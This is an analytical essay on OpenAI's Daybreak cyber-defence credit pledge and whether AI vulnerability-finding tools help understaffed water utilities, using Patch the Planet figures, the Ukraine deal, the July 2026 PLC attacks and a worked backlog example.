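The best published numbers come from Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits. By the start of November, according to OpenAI, it covered 65 open-source projects and had produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches.

The acceptance figure is the most persuasive because it depends on people outside OpenAI. Maintainers can reject bad patches, and they accepted 69% of these. Some of the rest may still be awaiting review. This supports the second step of the argument, that AI-assisted teams can find flaws in old, widely used code and write fixes that its maintainers want.

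OpenAI describes the 1,885 findings as issues raised for validation, so some may turn out to be false alarms or duplicates. By November, the number of patches was about a third of the number of findings, and the number of accepted patches was about a quarter. OpenAI doesn't say how severe the flaws are or how many users have installed the fixes.

These results depended on subsidised access and on expert researchers, who checked the findings and helped maintainers with the repairs. A water utility that gets only credits would lack that support. Its code is also private, so nobody outside the utility will spot a mistake in a patch. The project began in June, so its figures don't measure take-up of the pledge.

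### Take-up by December 2026

By early December, halfway through OpenAI's six-month period, recipients would have used about $500 million in credits if they had used them at an even rate. That would pay for more than eight million jobs at $60 each. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much recipients had used, how many organisations had applied or how many it had approved.

The most visible development came in September, when OpenAI announced on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly that it was offering Ukraine's government access to Daybreak. Ukraine's national cyber response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems, energy and telecommunications. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine*, cites a BBC report that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Daybreak Blue.

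A Ukrainian official said the government would use the tools to automate security work in critical infrastructure (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*). The summary attached to the article could make readers think Ukraine was getting the whole $1 billion, but OpenAI had announced that sum three weeks earlier for defenders around the world.

Outside experts received the Ukrainian deal more warmly, though still with reservations. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026) relays their comments to the BBC. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said anything that strengthens Ukraine's capable but overstretched defenders is welcome. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said technology companies support Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence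 they get in return. He added that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google.

Ukraine's defenders face constant attacks and have more work than they can handle, so in that respect they fit the supporters' argument well. But they are a national team with years of wartime experience, and success with Daybreak in Kyiv would be weak evidence that a rural water system in Kansas with one technician could use the same tools.

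Ukraine appears to be the only country OpenAI had publicly added since the pledge. Stan reports that OpenAI also said defenders in France, Germany and Poland use its cyber models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used them to find vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and OpenAI says all of these vulnerabilities now have fixes. This result is also encouraging, but it comes from a specialist agency, and OpenAI had already agreed by late June to give EU institutions access.

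In the United States, it is unclear how far the MS-ISAC pilot had progressed by December. If it lasts six months, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, full results could not arrive before March.

The Next Web's proposed test, growth from 2,000 organisations to 20,000, therefore has a starting figure but nothing to compare it with. To pass within the six months, OpenAI would have to add 3,000 organisations a month. Small utilities are hard to reach. Teale (2026) reported in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that the new Water Watch Center had heard from just over 100 systems between its launch in August and late November. The centre serves only one sector and is much less well known than OpenAI, but OpenAI would still need to add organisations at a much faster pace.

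OpenAI could also pass the test without helping many of the organisations it had in mind. Thousands of agencies and towns could join on the half-price terms OpenAI agreed with the federal government, and the total would rise even if none received credits or fixed any flaws.

OpenAI's only public target for the pledge is that recipients use up the credits by March. The August letter contains a better test. In it, OpenAI and its co-signatories asked security companies to measure their progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether the fixes work.

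## The case that staff and time are the real shortage

The main practical objection to the pledge is that OpenAI is offering better tools when the shortage is of staff, time and authority to act on what the tools find. Searching a utility's old tank program for flaws costs perhaps $60, but somebody then has to read the results and make the repairs. The Next Web wrote that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers".

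The Next Web wrote, confusingly, that the subsidy "addresses a capacity problem more than a capability one". It may have meant the capacity to pay, because it also argued that such software helps only organisations with somebody to read the output, and that most eligible organisations have nobody. It gave no figures for that last claim, which is plausible for small water systems but surely wrong for state governments and the larger regional banks, because they employ security staff.

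According to Axios, operators of essential services have long lacked the staff and time to improve their cyber defences, and many also need workers who understand how to protect physical equipment from digital threats. Training in AI tools does little to produce such workers. A security analyst could add a login check to the tank program without knowing that closing a valve too fast can burst a pipe, and the engineer who knows this may never have read any code.

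CSO Online reportedly quoted two industrial security specialists with similar worries. By that account, Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber warned against overloading utilities with tools they can't quickly act on, and Gus Serino of I&C Secure said AI can't assess a plant's architecture unless a person tells it what is there. Neither man is confirmed to have been talking about OpenAI's pledge, so their remarks are more safely read as views on AI tools in general.

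The tank program illustrates Serino's point. Its code shows that it sends settings to a controller at the pumping station, but not that a contractor later attached a cellular modem to the controller so he could adjust it from home. Someone who has opened the cabinet has to mention the modem.

A laboratory test qualifies this point, since it suggests that a model connected to the equipment can work out a lot for itself. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated industrial lab. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the control equipment in just over 16 minutes.

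But because an attacker needs only one route in, a defender needs a list of all of them, including the modem that doesn't appear on the office network. A utility would also be sensible not to let an AI agent explore a plant that is supplying a town with water.

### Why control systems are slow to repair

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. The one at the pumping station starts the pump when the tank runs low. It runs firmware, the built-in software that makes the device work, and a control program, which holds the rules for this pump. The manufacturer writes the firmware and usually keeps the source code private. An engineering contractor called an integrator often writes the control program.

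A utility may therefore have no controller code that a model can search. If the firmware has a flaw, the technician has to wait for the manufacturer to patch it, which may never happen for an old PLC. If the flaw is in the control program, the utility may have to bring back the integrator, who could be busy or out of business.

Even if the manufacturer publishes a patch, the technician can't install it while the PLC is running the pump, so the utility picks a night when demand is low and fills the tanks beforehand. Someone stands by to run the pump by hand. After loading the patch, the technician checks that the pump still stops when the tank is full and that the low-pressure alarm still sounds. Patching an office computer might take ten minutes and a restart.

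John Gallagher of Viakoo, a security vendor, told SiliconANGLE in comments on the August letter that the pace of this work is "glacial". He pointed to the wait for maintenance windows and the cost if equipment doesn't restart. A failed restart could force operators to work manually, and only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited the survey in a November report, where it called for better protection for equipment that nobody can patch.

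In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a 1 December post about control systems generally, Miller argues that owners have never been able to patch these systems at an attacker's speed, so they should take them off the open internet, put them behind one managed entry point and guard that entry point. The post starts from an alert that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published the day before. The agency found that new AI attack tools make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change the tactics or the vulnerabilities behind them. Miller also cites a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of 134,000 industrial control hosts that anyone online can reach.

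If Miller is right, a small utility's most urgent job is to set up a managed entry point, which takes equipment and someone to look after it. Daybreak credits don't pay for either. Miller's firm sells advice on industrial security, so he has an interest too, but governments have given similar advice. He quotes a Canadian government bulletin on AI agents, which warns that such AI "does not make established cyber security practices obsolete. It makes them more important."

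Some of Miller's own evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the weaknesses AI-assisted attackers have been exploiting since September include passwords left in code and missing login checks, and a model reading the code could find both. Booz Allen's 16-minute run also began with the edge of the network already breached, so defenses at the entry point protect a plant only until attackers get past them.

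### Two engineers and twelve findings a week

The Next Web's two engineers can stand in for a small team in a rough calculation. Every number here is an assumption.

After keeping the water running, the two engineers each have five hours a week for security, or 10 hours in total. Checking and repairing a finding takes 2.5 hours on average, so they fix four a week. Daybreak sends them 12 a week, including one serious finding that an outsider could use to interfere with the water supply.

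The backlog grows by eight findings a week. After six months, the engineers have received 312 findings and fixed 104, leaving 208. If Daybreak then stopped finding anything, they would need another year to clear the rest.

The table shows how the result changes with the order of work and the time each repair takes.

| How the team works for 26 weeks | Fixed | Left over | Serious ones left over |
|---|---|---|---|
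| In order of arrival | 104 | 208 | 17 or 18 |
| Most serious first, with the model's ranking | 104 | 208 | 0 |
| Most serious first, with the engineers spending 10 minutes ranking each finding | 83 | 229 | 0 |
| Most serious first, but half of the serious repairs wait for a manufacturer | 104 | 208 | 13 |
| Each repair takes 50 minutes of the engineers' time | 312 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking leaves the backlog the same size but makes it much less dangerous. If the engineers worked in order of arrival, they would spend week 26 on findings from week 9, while serious ones from week 10 onwards sat unread. With a good ranking, they repair each serious flaw in the week it arrives, and only minor ones remain in the backlog.

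This weakens the objection, because the flaws existed before anyone found them, and a team that can fix only four a week is safer if it knows which four are the worst. The organisation can therefore become harder to attack even if its long backlog looks like failure.

But the benefit depends on the model ranking flaws correctly. If it marks a serious flaw as minor, the engineers may not look at it for a year. Ranking flaws well also requires facts about the plant. For example, a missing login check on the page that changes pump settings is serious if the page reaches a live controller, but trivial if someone has disconnected that controller.

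Miller's reported warning about overload applies to the engineers' time. If they spend all 10 hours on Daybreak's findings, they have none left to take the modem off the pump controller, which could do more for security than fixing everything on the list. A utility could avoid this by running fewer searches, but OpenAI wants the credits used by March, which encourages it to run more.

### What the July attackers exploited

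The July attacks on American water systems are a useful test because officials described what the attackers exploited. *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026) reports that the attacks hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and others in six more states. The count of states later rose to at least 12.

CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline gives this as a number of utilities, but one utility could own several of the systems. Attackers may also have failed to get into some of them.

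The attackers locked operators out by changing the PLCs' passwords, and they also changed the devices' network addresses. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some towns issued boil-water notices and ran equipment by hand. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert dated 30 July, also lists loss of pressure and flooding. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

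The public evidence for the suspected link to Iran was thin. A memo to the water industry, obtained by DiMolfetta (2026) for *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence that it was behind the Minnesota attacks.

AI's role in the attacks is also unclear. Axios called them "seemingly AI-assisted". On 18 August, three federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common make of programmable logic controller (PLC), but according to SiliconANGLE, the warning was about scouting targets and developing attack methods. The warning makes it plausible that AI helped in the July attacks but doesn't establish that it did.

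According to *Feds’ Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure* (gHale, 2026), CISA's August guidance named much plainer weaknesses: systems that anyone can reach online, with poor settings, default passwords or outdated software. The FBI added that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, so an attacker who succeeded against one customer could do the same to others. One organisation also found that somebody had altered its control programs at several sites.

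| What officials described | Would a search of the code have caught it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| A PLC open to the internet, most often through a cellular modem | No. The code can be faultless and the modem still lets strangers in. |
| Default passwords | Only if someone had written the password into code or settings that the model could read. |
| Outdated software | Probably, but a list of version numbers would do the job more cheaply. The patch has to come from the manufacturer. |
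| The same weak network setup at several utilities | Possibly, if the supplier had asked for a review of its standard configuration. |
| Altered control programs | No. Afterwards, a model could compare the running program with a clean copy and explain the differences. |

Code review alone would therefore have prevented few of these attacks, because an attacker who can reach the pump controller through a modem does not need to exploit the missing login check in the tank program.

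That comparison is a little unfair to Daybreak, because OpenAI offers more than code review. OpenAI reported that the teams it helped after the attacks also examined system configurations, and a model that reads firewall settings can find a connection left open to outsiders. But a cellular modem usually gets its address from the phone company, so it may not appear in any of the utility's own settings. The technician would have to know the modem was there, and could then unplug it without a model's help.

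The timing of the official warnings is even more awkward for the pledge, because utilities already had a free, correct and short list of what to fix, and many had not acted on it. In early March EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) told utilities to limit PLCs' exposure to the internet, replace default passwords and set PLCs to a mode that blocks remote changes. By April the FBI (2026) and other agencies had issued a joint advisory on attacks against PLCs, which they updated on 22 July, days before the Minnesota incident. More than 100 systems were still open to attack that month.

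Some managers may never have seen the alerts, or may not have realised that their equipment matched the description. A tool that identifies the exact device and pumping station might get a response where a general warning did not, which is the strongest argument for Daybreak at such a utility.

Others may have known about the modem and kept it because they were short of staff. A modem lets one operator watch several sites that somebody would otherwise have to drive to, possibly at three in the morning. CISA's alternative, quoted in Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, is to send all necessary remote access through a secure gateway or something similar. For a utility in this position, the obstacle is the price of the gateway and the hours to set it up, so another security finding would not help.

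Where third parties set up a utility's systems, the credits might be better spent on them. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing centre, advised utilities to contact the integrators and vendors that support their control systems. An integrator with 50 customers has the code, the configurations and people who understand both. If OpenAI gave it Daybreak access, one corrected template could protect all 50. OpenAI said eligible "supporting organizations" can seek help, which might cover integrators, though its priority list doesn't name them.

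The July attacks may also be a poor guide to later ones. Attackers take the easiest way in, and once the modems are gone they will try harder routes. Experts told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that the expertise and effort needed to attack specialised control systems used to deter hackers, and that AI is removing this protection while giving defenders new abilities. If they are right, code review becomes more valuable to a utility after it has dealt with the basics.

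### Repairs falling behind elsewhere

Organizations other than small utilities also find flaws faster than they can repair them. The Next Web cited its earlier report that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than they could be patched. Patches also lagged behind findings in OpenAI's open-source project, even with expert help.

These figures come from large efforts to search widely used software, so they don't measure the backlog at any water utility. No such measurement seems to exist for Daybreak's recipients. The searches still add to the two engineers' work, because every patch a software maker eventually finishes is another update for them to test and install, whether or not they have ever used Daybreak.

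Hiring outside help has also become harder. Miller summarises a late-November Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most had seen October breach counts rise by 30% to 100%, and one, Sygnia, had three times the volume of the previous October. Reuters reported that overwhelmed firms were turning victims away, and a rural water system is unlikely to be among the first they help. These firms benefit from talk of rising demand, but they have little reason to exaggerate how many customers they refuse.

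Public bodies that can't afford a private firm have been able to ask MS-ISAC for help during incidents. But the centre already had less federal support after the 2025 cut, and OpenAI didn't specify any funding for the centre's staff when it announced the pilot. If the centre has to run the pilot with its existing staff, they will have less time for everyone else.

Jones (2026) writes in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that support grew after the July attacks for both stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them. At a utility with only two engineers, more money could pay for a third, while new rules without that money would give the existing two more paperwork.

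### How much of this OpenAI's reply meets

OpenAI accepts the premise of the objection. It wrote in the announcement that access to capable models is "only useful" if defenders have the training and support to use them, and that the aim is to fix vulnerabilities faster as well as find more of them. It offers recipients tested fixes, training and hands-on help.

The tested fixes are the most promising part. In the example, the backlog stops growing once a repair takes 50 minutes of an engineer's time, a third of the original time. This is believable for the tank program, because the technician only has to read a few lines and the test evidence before installing the fix. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many hours of human work a repair takes with and without Daybreak, and doing so could strengthen its case.

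The same help saves very little time on the pump controller. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the manufacturer and then for a safe night to stop the pump, and writing patches faster shortens neither wait. A community bank or county office runs mostly ordinary software, so it should benefit more from Daybreak than a water plant, although OpenAI and the press talked most about water.

Training takes staff time before it saves any. A two-day course for both engineers would take 32 hours, more than three weeks of the time they have for security. They could recover that time if the course taught them which findings they can safely ignore. But OpenAI's expertise is in models, and it would need MS-ISAC or somebody else to supply the knowledge of physical systems that Axios said was missing.

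Hands-on help answers the objection most directly because it adds people. Its value depends on how many, and OpenAI hasn't said. If a tenth of the billion pays for 1,000 specialists for six months, as assumed earlier, they would supply about a million hours at 40 hours a week. Shared among 2,000 organisations, that is 520 hours each, as much time as the two engineers have for security in a year. With The Next Web's figure of 20,000 organisations, each would get 52 hours, or about five weeks of the engineers' security time.
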